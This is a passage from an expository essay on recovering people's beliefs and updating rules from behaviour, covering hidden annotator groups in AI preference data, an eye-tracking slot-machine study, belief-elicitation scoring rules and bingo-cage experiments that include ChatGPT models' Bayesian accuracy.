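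Private knowledge breaks this method, because workers with the same history may choose differently based on what they know. Bunting and colleagues address this by assuming that undiscovered ability and luck are normally distributed. The next wage is then normally distributed among workers with the same history and the same known ability. Pooling workers with different known abilities produces a mixture of normal distributions, and a 1985 theorem by Bruni and Koch shows that, under certain conditions, there is only one way to separate such a mixture into its components, up to the choice of scale.

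A wage distribution with two humps could come from two groups of workers who know different things about themselves, or from one group whose luck tends to be good or bad, rarely in between. Assuming that luck is normally distributed rules out the second explanation. This assumption is common in this literature because it makes Bayesian updating easy to calculate, but here the identification of what people knew depends on it. If the researcher also has noisy measurements of known ability, such as aptitude test scores, these can replace the normality assumption.

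The number of periods needed is 2p + 1, where p is the number of separate undiscovered abilities, so one ability takes three periods. Known ability must be a single number within a bounded range. In an application to occupational choice, Bunting and colleagues found that workers learn a substantial amount about their abilities from their wages.

The method doesn't assume that workers are Bayesian, so they may be overoptimistic or look only at last year's wage. This makes the results more credible, but they describe how choices respond to experience, not how beliefs do. Recovering the updating rule requires further assumptions about how beliefs form and how they affect choices. Conversations also lack an outcome like wages, which vary continuously and respond to what the person is learning about. A forecasting tournament that recorded every forecaster's scores would suit the method better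 than a jury transcript.

### Brief and anonymous authors

Most of these methods need several statements that the analyst can link to the same person. Much of the text used to train language models comes from people who appear briefly, often under a username or no name at all. Someone who posts three times under three names looks like three people with one statement each. If every author appears only once, the analyst can't tell the mixed group from the uniform one, because half of all statements are "A" in both.

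Having many authors does not help with this. Suppose the mixed group posts on a forum, and after a news report the share of posts saying "A" rises from 50% to 58%. Readers may have found the report convincing, but the same rise would occur if nobody changed their mind and the first type posted more, writing 60% of the posts instead of 50%. Either way, a model trained on the posts could learn to predict "A" more often after the report.

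People on a forum also choose what to read. The three-period result requires the evidence to evolve in the same way for every type, which fails if excitable people seek out dramatic news. Kasahara and Shimotsu can allow for this, but their general solution again needs six periods. Saving each post as a separate document can add to the problem by discarding the links that the original site showed between an author's posts.

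Transcripts of named speakers have the opposite problem. A jury may provide hundreds of turns from each juror, but only from twelve people. With enough turns under stable conditions, an analyst could study each juror separately and avoid mixing people, but would still be uncertain what the jurors have in common with people outside the jury.

### Groups hidden in preference data

AI companies face a version of this problem when they train models on people's preferences. Usually, annotators see two responses and pick the better one. The training method assumes that each response has a reward, a score for how good it is, and that a larger difference in reward makes the choice more predictable.

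*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves that if each annotator compares only one pair of responses, the data cannot reveal the groups among annotators, even if there are infinitely many of them. In the proof, half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Each response in any pair therefore wins 50% of the time, just as it would if nobody had any tastes at all.

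Offering three responses instead of two can distinguish annotators who disagree from annotators who have no preference. Suppose half the annotators like short answers and half like long ones, and each group's reward drops by 2 from its favourite length to medium and by 2 again from medium to its least favourite. In any pair, each answer wins half the time, just as it would if annotators had no preference. But when annotators choose the best of all three, only 12% pick the medium answer, because it is nobody's favourite, compared with 33% if they had no preference.

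The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, shows that the whole distribution of tastes can be recovered when each person makes just one choice among three or more options. It assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response and that noise in choices follows a particular formula. The responses must also vary enough in their features, and annotators' tastes must not affect which responses they see. Linking many two-way choices by the same person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

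Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator made a single choice between personality descriptions. Their method alternates between estimating each annotator's group and training a separate model for each group. With three-way choices, the best model for each of the opposite personalities predicted preferences correctly 58% of the time, up from 52% and 55% with two-way choices. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. With the true group labels and plenty of data, accuracy was 71% to 77%, so the method did not achieve most of the possible gain.

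*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a separate argument. It finds that asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal how their preferences for different responses are correlated, which pairwise comparisons cannot do.

Hidden groups matter even to a company that only wants to know the average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons do not determine it. Suppose 70% of people prefer short answers by 1 unit and 30% prefer long ones by 4. Short answers win 52% of comparisons, although the average reward is half a unit higher for long ones. If everyone instead preferred short answers by 0.07 units, short answers would win just as often.

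Disagreement may also come from people who have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe what could explain an even split between two responses to a single question. The annotators may be two groups with firm and opposite views, identical people whose preferences vary from moment to moment, or people who consider the responses equal and pick one because the form requires it. Any mixture of these would also fit, because anonymous two-way choices show only the overall split.

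Letting annotators abstain reveals how many have no preference. Asking the same person twice reveals lasting differences, because

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = persistent disagreement / 2

where persistent disagreement is the variance across people of their average answer, counting "A" as +1 and "B" as −1. In our mixed group, two people disagree 50% of the time, and one person's two answers disagree 18% of the time. The difference is 0.32, so persistent disagreement is 0.64. That is correct, since the types' average answers are +0.8 and −0.8.

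But the formula also gives 0.64 for the uniform group, where everyone follows the same rule and nobody's stance lasts. Saravanan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a person's two answers are independent given their type. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it to seem consistent violates that assumption. Asking a third time, or waiting long enough between questions for the annotator to forget the first answer, would help detect the problem.

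## How a second measurement reveals beliefs: the eye-tracking experiment

Asking people more questions produces more words, but those words follow the same reporting rule. A different kind of measurement can help separate what people believe from how they express it. In *Nonparametric learning rules from bandit experiments*, Hu, Kayaba and Shum (2013) tracked people's eyes while they gambled and used their gaze as a second noisy measure of their beliefs.

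The gamblers' choices alone would not have been enough to recover their beliefs, because many different beliefs can lead to the same choices, as *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) also finds.

### Two slot machines

Kayaba's thesis, *Essays on Learning and Econometrics* (2013), includes the study and describes the experiment in detail. Twenty-one people, mostly from the California Institute of Technology, each played 200 rounds on a pair of slot machines, one blue and one green. At any time one machine was good and the other bad. The good one paid 50 cents with probability 0.7 and the bad one with probability 0.4. Otherwise, the player lost 50 cents. After each round, the machines had a 15% chance of swapping roles. The players knew all these probabilities, but not which machine was good. Economists call this kind of task a two-armed bandit.

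A Bayesian who starts at 50% and wins on green multiplies the odds that green is good by 7/4, which gives 64%. Allowing for a possible swap lowers this to 60% for the next round. A loss on green is slightly stronger evidence than a win because it halves the odds, which leaves the Bayesian at 38% after the same allowance.

The swapping makes beliefs easier to study. In many bandit tasks, a player has reason to try the machine that looks worse to learn about it. Here each result gives information about both machines, and Kayaba's simulations showed that the best strategy is to pick the one more likely to be good. An ideal player's choice therefore depends only on their current belief. Players also never stay certain for long, so the same updating rule can apply from the first round to the last.

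Each round began with the player looking at a cross in the middle of the screen. The machines then appeared on randomly chosen sides, and the player pressed a key to choose one. The researchers subtracted the time spent looking at green from the time spent looking at blue, and divided the result by the total time before the choice. After adjusting for how much this measure varied within each player, they sorted the 4,200 rounds into 1,887 with gaze towards green, 1,773 towards blue and 540 in between. In a pilot, they had tried asking players for their beliefs, but this made the sessions too long.

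### Recovering gaze and choice

The method uses where a player looked in the previous round, where they look now, and which machine they choose. It assumes that once we know the player's current belief, these three things are independent of each other. Then

P(look at i and choose green, given a look at j last round) = Σ P(look at i given belief) × P(choose green given belief) × P(belief given a look at j last round)

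with the sum running over the levels of belief. Put the first set of probabilities on the right into a matrix B, the second along the diagonal of a matrix D, and the third into a matrix C. The left-hand side is a matrix A, which the analyst can count from the data. Ignoring the choice gives a second countable matrix, G, with the probability of each gaze given the previous gaze. So

A = BDC and G = BC

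Multiplying A by the inverse of G removes C:

AG⁻¹ = BDC × C⁻¹B⁻¹ = BDB⁻¹

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. For BDB⁻¹, the eigenvectors are the columns of B and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of D. The analyst can therefore work out how people look and choose at each level of belief without observing their beliefs.

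Suppose there are just two kinds of gaze, mostly at green and mostly at blue, and two levels of belief. Written row by row, the observed matrices are

A = [[0.54, 0.24], [0.21, 0.26]]

G = [[0.65, 0.40], [0.35, 0.60]]

The first column covers players who looked mostly at green last round, and the first row covers looking mostly at green now. So 65% of players who looked at green last round look at it again, and 54% both look at it and choose it. The inverse of G is [[2.4, −1.6], [−1.4, 2.6]]. The top left entry of AG⁻¹ is 0.54 × 2.4 − 0.24 × 1.4 = 0.96, and the whole matrix is

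AG⁻¹ = [[0.96, −0.24], [0.14, 0.34]]

Its eigenvalues solve x² − 1.3x + 0.36 = 0, so they are 0.9 and 0.4. The eigenvector for 0.9 is (0.8, 0.2), because

0.96 × 0.8 − 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.72 = 0.9 × 0.8

0.14 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.2 = 0.18 = 0.9 × 0.2

The eigenvector for 0.4 is (0.3, 0.7). Any multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, but the entries here are probabilities, so those in each eigenvector must add up to one. So in one hidden state, players look mostly at green 80% of the time and choose it 90% of the time, while in the other the figures are 30% and 40%.

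The calculation fails if players choose green equally often in both states, because the eigenvalues are then equal and every list of numbers is an eigenvector. It also fails if the previous gaze doesn't help predict the present one, because G then has no inverse.

### Recovering the updating rule

The second step takes only the rounds with a particular choice and result, such as choosing green and losing. Let H contain the probability of each combination of gaze in that round (columns) and gaze in the next (rows). Let L contain the same probabilities for beliefs. Gaze depends on belief in the same way in both rounds, so

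H = BLBᵀ, and therefore L = B⁻¹H(Bᵀ)⁻¹

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged. Dividing each column of L by its total gives the updating rule after a loss on green.

To continue the example, suppose players choose green and lose in 30% of all rounds, and H = [[0.137, 0.053], [0.053, 0.057]]. The formula then gives L = [[0.2, 0], [0, 0.1]]. The off-diagonal entries are zero, so nobody moved from one belief to the other. Of those who looked mostly at green when they lost, 28% looked mostly at blue in the next round, but that shift was entirely noise in the gaze.

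Both steps need only two consecutive rounds from each player. Without a second measurement, the general theorem for a stable law of motion requires four.

### Slow to give up on a loser

Hu and colleagues used three levels of belief, called "green", "not sure" and "blue". According to their estimates, players who favoured a machine chose it 99% of the time, whichever its colour, while unsure players chose green 44% of the time. Gaze was noisier than choice, as players who favoured green looked mostly at green in 86% of rounds, and those who favoured blue looked mostly at blue in 84%.

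Kayaba compared the estimated updating rule with a Bayesian rule and with a reinforcement learner, which keeps a running value for each machine and moves it part of the way towards each new result. The table gives the chance that a player who favours a machine and chooses it still favours it in the next round.

| Choice and result | Participants | Bayesian | Reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|
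| Green, win | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Green, loss | 57% | 29% | 65% |
| Blue, win | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Blue, loss | 54% | 31% | 66% |

The published paper's main finding is that people are more reluctant to "update down" after failures than to "update up" after successes. A Bayesian should do the opposite and respond slightly more strongly to failures.

In Kayaba's simulations, the median Bayesian won $17 and the median player using the participants' estimated rules won $13. The published paper puts the shortfall at about 25% of the participants' average earnings. Random guessing earns $10 on average, so the participants' rules gained less than half as much over guessing as a Bayesian did. The reinforcement learner also won $13, as did a player who usually repeated a winning choice and tossed a coin after a loss, so we can't tell from earnings which of these rules people follow.

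Some of the estimates are very uncertain. The 57% estimate has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Estimates of how players updated after choosing against their own belief have standard errors of up to 27 points, because players rarely made such choices.

In an earlier draft, *Nonparametric Learning Rules from Bandit Experiments*, Hu, Kayaba and Shum (2010) drew a different lesson from the same three-level estimates. They emphasised that beliefs moved in jumps. After losing on green, players who had favoured it either stayed with green or went straight to blue, and the estimated chance of becoming unsure was zero. They also reported that the recovered beliefs correlated more closely with a reinforcement learner's (0.59) than with a Bayesian's (0.53), but they did not compare earnings.

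Kayaba's Bayesian model never switches to blue after a win on green. A 15% chance that the machines swapped is a reason to be less confident in green, but not to favour blue. The possible swap therefore doesn't make the 11% chance of switching consistent with optimal updating, although the draft said it did.

### Gaze that follows the choice

The calculation assumes that gaze and choice are independent once belief is known. Other experiments give reason to doubt this. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* describes a study in which people chose between snacks they had already rated. They more often chose the snack they had looked at for longer, even when they had rated both the same. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* notes that experimenters can make people more likely to choose an option by drawing their gaze to it, and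 that people's gaze gradually moves towards the option they end up choosing.

If gaze depended only on the choice, the calculation would give eigenvalues of 1 and 0, and the hidden states would simply be "chose green" and "chose blue". The estimates, 98.7% for players who favour green and 0.6% for those who favour blue, are very close to those eigenvalues.

The recovered beliefs also behave much like the choices. Participants repeated a winning choice 87% of the time on green and 88% on blue, and a losing choice 51% and 49% of the time. A model trained only on the key presses would reproduce this asymmetry, but the eye-tracking data are needed to attribute it to how participants updated their beliefs rather than how they chose given those beliefs. Kayaba concludes that participants chose almost optimally given their beliefs, so most of their lost earnings came from poor updating. If their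 gaze partly followed their choices, those choices would probably seem to depend on beliefs more closely than they did, and some of the lost earnings would be due to how participants chose.

The researchers checked for this in several ways. Ignoring the last stretch of gaze before the key press hardly changed the estimates. Among rounds with the same choice, gaze towards blue mostly rose with the probability a Bayesian would have given blue, which is good evidence that gaze carries information beyond the choice itself. A hidden state that merely copied the choice would not need a third level, so Kayaba also tested whether unsure players updated differently from players who favoured the machine they chose. Only two of these four tests were significant at the 5% level, and only one of four similar tests on the players' next choices was.

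The method also assumes that, for a given belief, where people look doesn't depend on where they looked in the previous round. The cross in the middle of the screen helped this assumption hold by making everyone start from the same place. When Kayaba dropped the assumption, players who favoured green looked mostly at green 85% of the time if they had done so in the previous round, and 78% if they had looked mostly at blue. The difference is within the margin of error.

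### One rule and three levels

Pooling the players assumes that they all share the same rules, but their choices suggest they don't. After losing on green, one participant chose it again 11% of the time and another 89%. The average of 51% looks like random choice, but only four of the 21 participants repeated green between 40% and 60% of the time. The estimated reluctance to update downwards may therefore describe some participants well and others not at all. The researchers found few differences when they analysed Caltech students and community members separately, but this doesn't rule out large differences within each group. With only 200 rounds per person, separate estimates of each participant's rule would be very imprecise.

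Three levels of belief are also a coarse summary. A Bayesian who has won four times in a row on green gives it a probability of 71%, which falls to 53% after a loss. One who has won only once gives it 60%, which falls to 45%. Both count as "green" before the loss, but only the second favours the other option afterwards. The next belief therefore depends on more than the recorded level, which breaks the Markov condition.

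With four gaze categories instead of three, the matrix G came much closer to having no inverse, and estimates with four or more levels of belief were unreliable. The 2010 draft's two-level version gave a result that Hu and colleagues found puzzling. Players who favoured blue but chose green were slightly more likely to switch to favouring green after a loss (30%) than after a win (25%). The three-level results for such players made more sense on the whole, but they were still imprecise.

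### Belief or mood?

The eigenvalue calculation gives a list of hidden states and how players look and choose in each one, but it doesn't show what the states are. Suppose the players had no beliefs about the machines and were instead in one of two lasting moods that affected where they looked and what they chose. The matrices A and G could be the same, and then the eigenvectors and eigenvalues would be too.

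Hu and colleagues connect the states to beliefs by assuming that average gaze towards blue rises with belief that blue is the good machine. This assumption orders the states, so in the worked example (0.8, 0.2) belongs to players who favour green rather than players who favour blue but prefer to look at the other machine. It is also the only assumption in the calculation about what the states represent. The others, such as independence and different choice probabilities in each state, could also hold if the states were moods such as boredom and alertness. But we would then have no reason to expect the states to correspond to gaze towards one colour.

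The name is therefore justified only to the extent that the ordering assumption is. Kayaba cites a 2003 experiment by Shimojo and colleagues in which people's gaze drifted towards the face they found more attractive. The drift was much weaker when they had to pick the less attractive face, which suggests that gaze reflects liking as well as choice. Although liking is different from belief, the main reason to prefer a machine in this task is that it seems more likely to pay. According to the 2010 draft, the hidden state in an ordinary bandit would also include the value of trying a machine to learn about it. That value is close to zero with the swapping machines, so it is unlikely to be part of what the researchers recovered.

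States other than belief could also satisfy the ordering assumption. A player might feel attached to blue after choosing it, look at it longer and choose it again without thinking it more likely to pay. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, show that if a model leaves out the habit of repeating choices, people can seem to learn differently from good and bad results. Hu and colleagues' model does not represent this habit separately. If habit also draws the player's gaze, some of the apparent reluctance to give up on a losing machine could be habit.

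Even if the states are beliefs, they can be ordered but not assigned probabilities, as in the general theorem. An eye tracker could distinguish the two urn speakers who believed 70% and 60% but talked alike only if their gaze responded to belief. To tell which speaker held which belief, the analyst would also have to know that both speakers' gaze responds to belief in the same way.

### Words in place of gaze

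Suppose the researchers had recorded what players said before each choice instead of tracking their eyes. The same calculation would require that, given a player's belief, their words did not depend on their choice. "I'm going with blue" violates this condition because it states the choice. If players only said things like this, the calculation would return the choice as the hidden state. "Green has lost twice" doesn't state a choice, but it depends on the results as well as the belief. Two players who both give green a 40% chance may have seen different results and describe them differently.

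A player's words would also have to be independent of what the player said in the previous round. Looking at a cross resets the eyes, but a conversation has no comparable reset. The analyst would have to sort the remarks into a few categories, since 4,200 rounds were enough for only three kinds of gaze. All the players would also need to follow the same reporting rule.

Statisticians use related calculations on text. *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (2012) recovers hidden groups from at least three observations that are independent given the group, and applies the same approach to the topics of documents. *Implementing spectral methods for hidden Markov models with real-valued emissions* (2014) describes the simplest such model, in which each document has one topic and each word is drawn independently given that topic. This model simplifies writing a great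 deal, but it can be good enough to find topics, because anyone can check whether the most common words in each group belong together.

This success would be a problem with jurors' remarks and votes, because both can change with the topic. When a jury discusses the alibi, for example, its members may use different words and also vote to acquit more often. A calculation based on words and votes could then recover the topic instead of anyone's belief. An ordering assumption might not expose the mistake, because talk about the alibi would also sound more favourable to the defendant. The slot-machine players had only two machines to look at, so there were few possible explanations for a difference in gaze. Jurors can talk about anything, so the analyst would have to rule out many more explanations before calling the hidden state a belief.

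## Data that would separate the remaining explanations

Besides tracking people's eyes, someone planning to record a deliberation can ask people for probabilities along the way, control the evidence, bring the same people back for more cases, or ask how they would decide hypothetical ones. Each option settles something that words alone can't, but each also relies on an assumption about people that its own data can't fully check.

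### Asking for a probability

The obvious way to find out whether someone who says "I lean A" is at 70% or 60% is to ask them. Economists usually pay for accurate answers, and one popular payment scheme is the binarized scoring rule. A person who reports a probability q for urn A wins a fixed prize with probability

1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is A, or 1 − q² if it is B

If their true belief is p, their overall chance of winning is highest when they report q = p. Any other report lowers it by (q − p)², so a small misreport makes little difference. For example, someone who is 80% sure of A wins 84% of the time by reporting 80% and 83% of the time by reporting 70%. Reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is, which may appeal to people who dislike uncertainty.

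In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this scheme on students. They told the students the chance that a red urn had been selected, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report it. This takes no inference, so a wrong answer is an error in reporting, not in updating. When students saw exactly how each report affected their chances of winning, 41.5% of their reports were wrong. When they knew only that honesty gave them the best chance, 21.7% were wrong. For probabilities other than 50%, the error rates were further apart, at 53% and 20%, and over half of the wrong reports in the first group lay between the true number and 50%. A calculator that showed the overall chance of winning reduced the 53% to 40%.

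This bias would distort an estimate of c. A Bayesian who has seen two net red draws believes A at 84%. If they report 75%, an analyst who takes the report literally will estimate their c at 0.65 and conclude that they update sluggishly. Danz and colleagues also repeated a well-known study of why men enter competitions more often than women. Without the payment details, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain the difference in entry. The gap in confidence disappeared when the details were provided.

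Other schemes have similar problems. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews the experimental tests and concludes that the incentives in the most popular schemes discourage honest reports. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Sun, 2022) finds that explaining the payments also increased false reports under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) mechanism, an older scheme in which the reported probability affects the payoff of a second lottery.

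It therefore seems wise to tell people that honesty pays without showing them the formula, and to include some questions where they are told the probability. If someone reports 72% when told the probability is 80%, the analyst can correct their other reports accordingly. This assumes that people distort probabilities they work out themselves in the same way as ones they are told.

Asking people to report their beliefs may also change how they think. A juror who has to name a number every ten minutes might examine the evidence more carefully, or might defend the last number. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants reported a probability after every clue, and some also received messages saying there was no new information. These participants changed their reports after 62% of such messages, and the average change was 5 percentage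 points, counting unchanged reports as zero. Some of the changes could be reconsideration prompted by the question, and some could be imprecise use of the slider, which started without a marker each time, so participants had to find their old position again. To measure the effect of asking, researchers would need to leave a random half of the participants unasked and compare the two groups' final decisions.

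### Stated beliefs alongside decisions

The three jurors who always reached the same verdict would be easy to tell apart if they stated their probabilities of guilt, because Ben started with a lower probability than the other two and Ann needed a higher one to convict.

Bonhomme and Denis, in *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, develop a general method for such data. Their main example is household spending, where they assume that

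spending = φ(income, beliefs about next year's income, assets) + noise

The function φ can differ between households. Beliefs change over time while tastes are assumed to stay the same, so following a household through several surveys helps separate the two. The number of surveys limits how much φ can differ between households, and the Italian data include income expectations for only two consecutive surveys.

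Bonhomme and Denis want to predict what a household would do under a new income tax. A permanent tax lowers both current and expected income, and a regression of spending on current income alone would mix the effects of the two. If the data include people's stated beliefs about future income, the analyst can vary current and expected income separately. Bonhomme and Denis find that these beliefs affect spending even among people with the same current income, and that including them changes the predicted effects of a tax.

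Like Hu and Shum's theorem, the method needs a memory condition, here that current beliefs are enough to predict future ones. It also assumes that the tax leaves φ unchanged, including how people later update their beliefs. To make a prediction, the analyst must supply an updating rule for how the tax changes beliefs now. Bonhomme and Denis assume that a permanent 10% tax lowers expected income by exactly 10%. Panels like this are therefore better at showing how people act on their beliefs than how they would revise them after unfamiliar news. To learn how people revise their beliefs, the analyst needs to observe beliefs or words responding to news of known strength.

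### Announcing the odds

In the original urn example, the two urns were equally likely at the start. Suppose the experimenter instead chooses the starting odds at random for each round and announces them. Let L be the announced log-odds of A. If people take L at face value, then

log-odds of saying "I lean A" = kL + kc × 0.847 × (net red draws)

Comparing rounds with different values of L but the same draws gives k. Comparing rounds with the same L but different draws gives kc, and dividing by k gives c. The announced odds therefore make it possible to separate responsiveness from expressiveness without anyone having to state a probability.

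The first two speakers in this table are the ones who could not be told apart earlier.

| Announced chance of A | Draw | c = 1, k = 3 | c = 0.5, k = 6 | c = 0.5, k = 6, also halves L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | one red | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 60% | none | 77% | 92% | 77% |
| 60% | one white | 21% | 47% | 21% |

Each percentage is the chance that a speaker says "I lean A". Changing the starting odds slightly separates the first two speakers before anyone draws a ball. The first speaker's slope in L is 3 (1.216 / 0.405), and the second's is 6.

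The method can fail with someone like the third speaker, who gives both the announced odds and the balls half their proper weight and always talks like the first speaker. If people multiply L by an unknown factor a, the analyst can recover only ka and kc, and therefore the ratio c/a. The analyst can still use this ratio to tell whether someone gives the draws too much weight relative to the starting odds, but it is 1 both for a perfect Bayesian and for someone who responds half as much as they should to everything.

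When students did not see the payment formula, nearly 80% of their reports of known probabilities were exactly right, which gives some support for taking L at face value. However, a person can repeat a number correctly and then neglect it when forming a belief.

Drawing the odds and the evidence at random also stops people from choosing what they read, so an excitable person is no more likely than anyone else to get dramatic evidence. The method works only where researchers know how strong the evidence is. They can randomly decide whether a mock jury hears a certain witness and measure how the testimony affects the verdict, but nobody knows by how much that testimony should multiply the odds of guilt.

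### People and chatbots at the bingo cages

*Who is More Bayesian* applies this approach to real choices by reanalysing two experiments by El-Gamal and Grether, in which 336 students saw balls drawn from one of two bingo cages and guessed which cage it was. A die or similar device selected the cage, and the students knew the odds, which varied from trial to trial. In two further experiments, by Holt and Smith, 46 people reported the probability that the balls came from cage A instead of choosing a cage.

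The model has a belief stage and a choice stage. In the notation used here, they are

log-odds of belief in A = b + a × L + c × (log-likelihood ratio of the sample)

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R/σ) × (2 × belief − 1)))

The log-likelihood ratio is the amount the sample should add to the log-odds, b is a constant lean towards one cage, R is the reward for a correct guess, and σ is the amount of noise in the choice. A noisy Bayesian has b = 0, a = c = 1 and σ > 0. Someone who relies too much on the sample has c > a, and someone who relies too much on the starting odds has a > c.

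Binary choices identify only the ratio R/σ, because doubling both the reward and the noise leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The scale of belief is harder to identify. In this model, choice depends on the belief itself and not on its log-odds, so even someone certain of A chooses it with log-odds of only R/σ. This limit on reliability makes it possible to distinguish people who look identical under the simpler urn formula, but only when the evidence is extreme.

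Suppose one person has a = c = 1 and R/σ = 4, and another has a = c = 0.5 and R/σ = 8. When a Bayesian would give A a 60% probability, they choose A 69.0% and 69.2% of the time, respectively. When a Bayesian would give A a 99% probability, the first person errs about once in 50 trials and the second about once in 700, so an analyst would need many very easy trials to tell them apart. *Who is More Bayesian* relies on starting probabilities close to 0 or 1 to identify the scale of belief from choices, and finds that in practice the choices identify it only weakly. The estimated scale also depends on the formula for noise, because people who sometimes press the wrong key will make mistakes on easy trials whatever they believe.

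Reported probabilities avoid much of this difficulty, because the analyst can calculate b, a and c by comparing each report with L and the sample. The reports still have to be honest, and Holt and Smith paid for them using the BDM scheme, which Sun found can increase false reports. If a person shrinks every log-odds by the same factor when reporting, the estimates of a and c will both be too small by that factor, and the person will look like someone who underreacts to everything.

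The researchers strongly reject the hypothesis that Bayes' rule governs people's choices. About half the people were noisy Bayesians, and nearly half of those were noisy enough to often miss the best choice. Others relied too much on the sample or on the starting odds. Yet on average people earned 96% of what a perfect Bayesian would expect to earn. The reward was the same for both cages, so a person only had to pick the more likely one, and someone who halves all the log-odds will always do that.

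Unequal rewards make such errors costly, and the December 2025 revision of *Who is More Bayesian* shows that only a person with Bayesian beliefs and no choice noise can choose optimally under every reward scheme. Unequal rewards could therefore separate the first and third speakers in the table above. Suppose a correct guess of B pays three times as much as a correct guess of A. A is then the better guess only when its probability is above 75%. After two net red draws from even odds, the first speaker gives A a probability of 84% and the third gives it 70%. If they apply their usual k to the distance between their log-odds and the log-odds of 75%, the first guesses A 86% of the time and the third 18%. Varying the rewards would identify k even if people underweight the announced odds, provided they take the money at face value and care only about it.

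The researchers also gave the problems to three generations of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5, released in 2022, ignored the starting odds (a = 0), so announcing different odds would reveal nothing about its k. It was 75% efficient, measured against a perfect Bayesian's expected earnings. GPT-4 reached 93%, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, reached 99%. The researchers read the models' written working and found that the later two used Bayes' rule and that most of their errors were algebra mistakes. GPT-4o's near-perfect score shows that a model can learn from a great deal of human writing without updating like the people in these experiments, only about half of whom were noisy Bayesians. But the models were asked to solve the problems, not to imitate students, so the scores don't measure how well they could imitate them.

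### Bringing the same person back

Varying the odds between people is not enough to recover k if people start with private hunches. Suppose everyone has c = 1 and k = 3, but half of them have a lasting suspicion, as strong as the evidence from one red ball, that the experimenter favours A, and the other half have an equally strong suspicion that the experimenter favours B. With even odds and no draws, half of all statements will be "I lean A". When the announced chance of A rises to 60%, the first group says it 98% of the time and the second group 21%. The average is 59%, so an analyst who assumes everyone is alike will estimate k at 0.93 instead of 3.

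With several rounds from each person, the analyst can estimate the hunch and k separately. The hunch shows up as a lean when the odds are even, and k shows up in how much that lean changes when the odds move. A precise estimate takes many more statements per person than the minimum needed for identification. If a person without a hunch has k = 3, ten rounds at announced odds of 60% give an estimate of k with a standard error of about 1.9, too large to reliably distinguish that person from someone with k = 6. A hundred rounds reduce the standard error to about 0.6.

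Repeated cases help only if the person's rules stay the same and one case doesn't influence the next. In the bingo-cage experiments, people did only slightly better in the last third of trials than in the first. But the experimenters deliberately gave no feedback, and a jury that learned it had convicted an innocent person would probably be more careful next time. *Who is More Bayesian* found that the same people's estimated rules shifted between designs of the experiment, so a rule measured in one setting may not carry over even to a similar one.

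Albertazzi and colleagues tested this directly by giving different people the same statistical problem in different forms. They recruited 379 participants in Siena and paid each for an initial probability and ten further reports. Participants knew that each round had a 45% chance of giving them a clue favouring the true answer, a 30% chance of one favouring the wrong answer and a 25% chance of an irrelevant clue. A relevant clue should therefore multiply the odds of the answer it favours by 1.5, and an irrelevant one should leave the odds unchanged.

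One group saw coloured balls from two urns, with white balls as the irrelevant clues. Another read about two people suspected of thefts in a small town, and the irrelevant clues were details of the investigation that named neither suspect. A third group read the same story, but with those details replaced by messages saying there was no new information.

After an irrelevant clue, many participants in the story group moved straight to 50%, even when they had been fairly sure of one suspect. The researchers fitted four updating rules to each participant's reports and chose the best fit, penalizing extra parameters. Two of the rules are Bayesian but allow each person their own responsiveness, much like c. They differ only in whether an irrelevant clue leaves the belief unchanged or resets it to 50%. Under the other two, belief jumps to complete certainty after every relevant clue.

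| Best-fitting rule | Urns | Story | Story with no-information messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian style, ignores irrelevant clues | 66% | 47% | 83% |
| Bayesian style, resets to 50% | 22% | 37% | 9% |
| Jumps to certainty, ignores irrelevant clues | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Jumps to certainty, resets to 50% | 11% | 10% | 3% |

People were randomly assigned to the versions, so the presentation itself must have changed how they responded. An updating rule measured with urns may therefore not apply to a jury, whose evidence comes as a story full of irrelevant details.

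The shares are more reliable than any one person's label. Over ten rounds, the average participant saw two or three irrelevant clues, and 22 participants saw none. For those 22, the resetting and non-resetting versions of a rule make identical predictions.

Repeated reports also help show whether a reset happened in the belief or only in the report. Suppose a participant who thinks one suspect is 80% likely to be the thief drops to 50% after an irrelevant clue, and then gets a clue pointing to that same suspect. If their belief went back to 50%, a Bayesian update takes it to 60%. If it stayed at 80%, the update takes it to 86%. In the story group, reports after a reset were on average 19 percentage points away from the update starting at the old belief, and 4 points away from the update starting at 50%. For the urns, the differences were 16 and 2 points.

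This is good evidence against a momentary slip of the slider, but a more lasting change in reporting remains possible. A report of 50% earns the same whoever the thief is. Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that irrelevant details may make people unsure which probability is right, and that some then choose this safe answer. They did not measure this uncertainty, so the classification describes how reports change but not why.

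### Hypothetical cases matched to real ones

Asking the same person to decide more real cases is often impractical, but asking about hypothetical cases is easy. However, people often don't do what they say they would. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) treats the answers as signs of what kind of person is answering, so they don't have to be accurate predictions.

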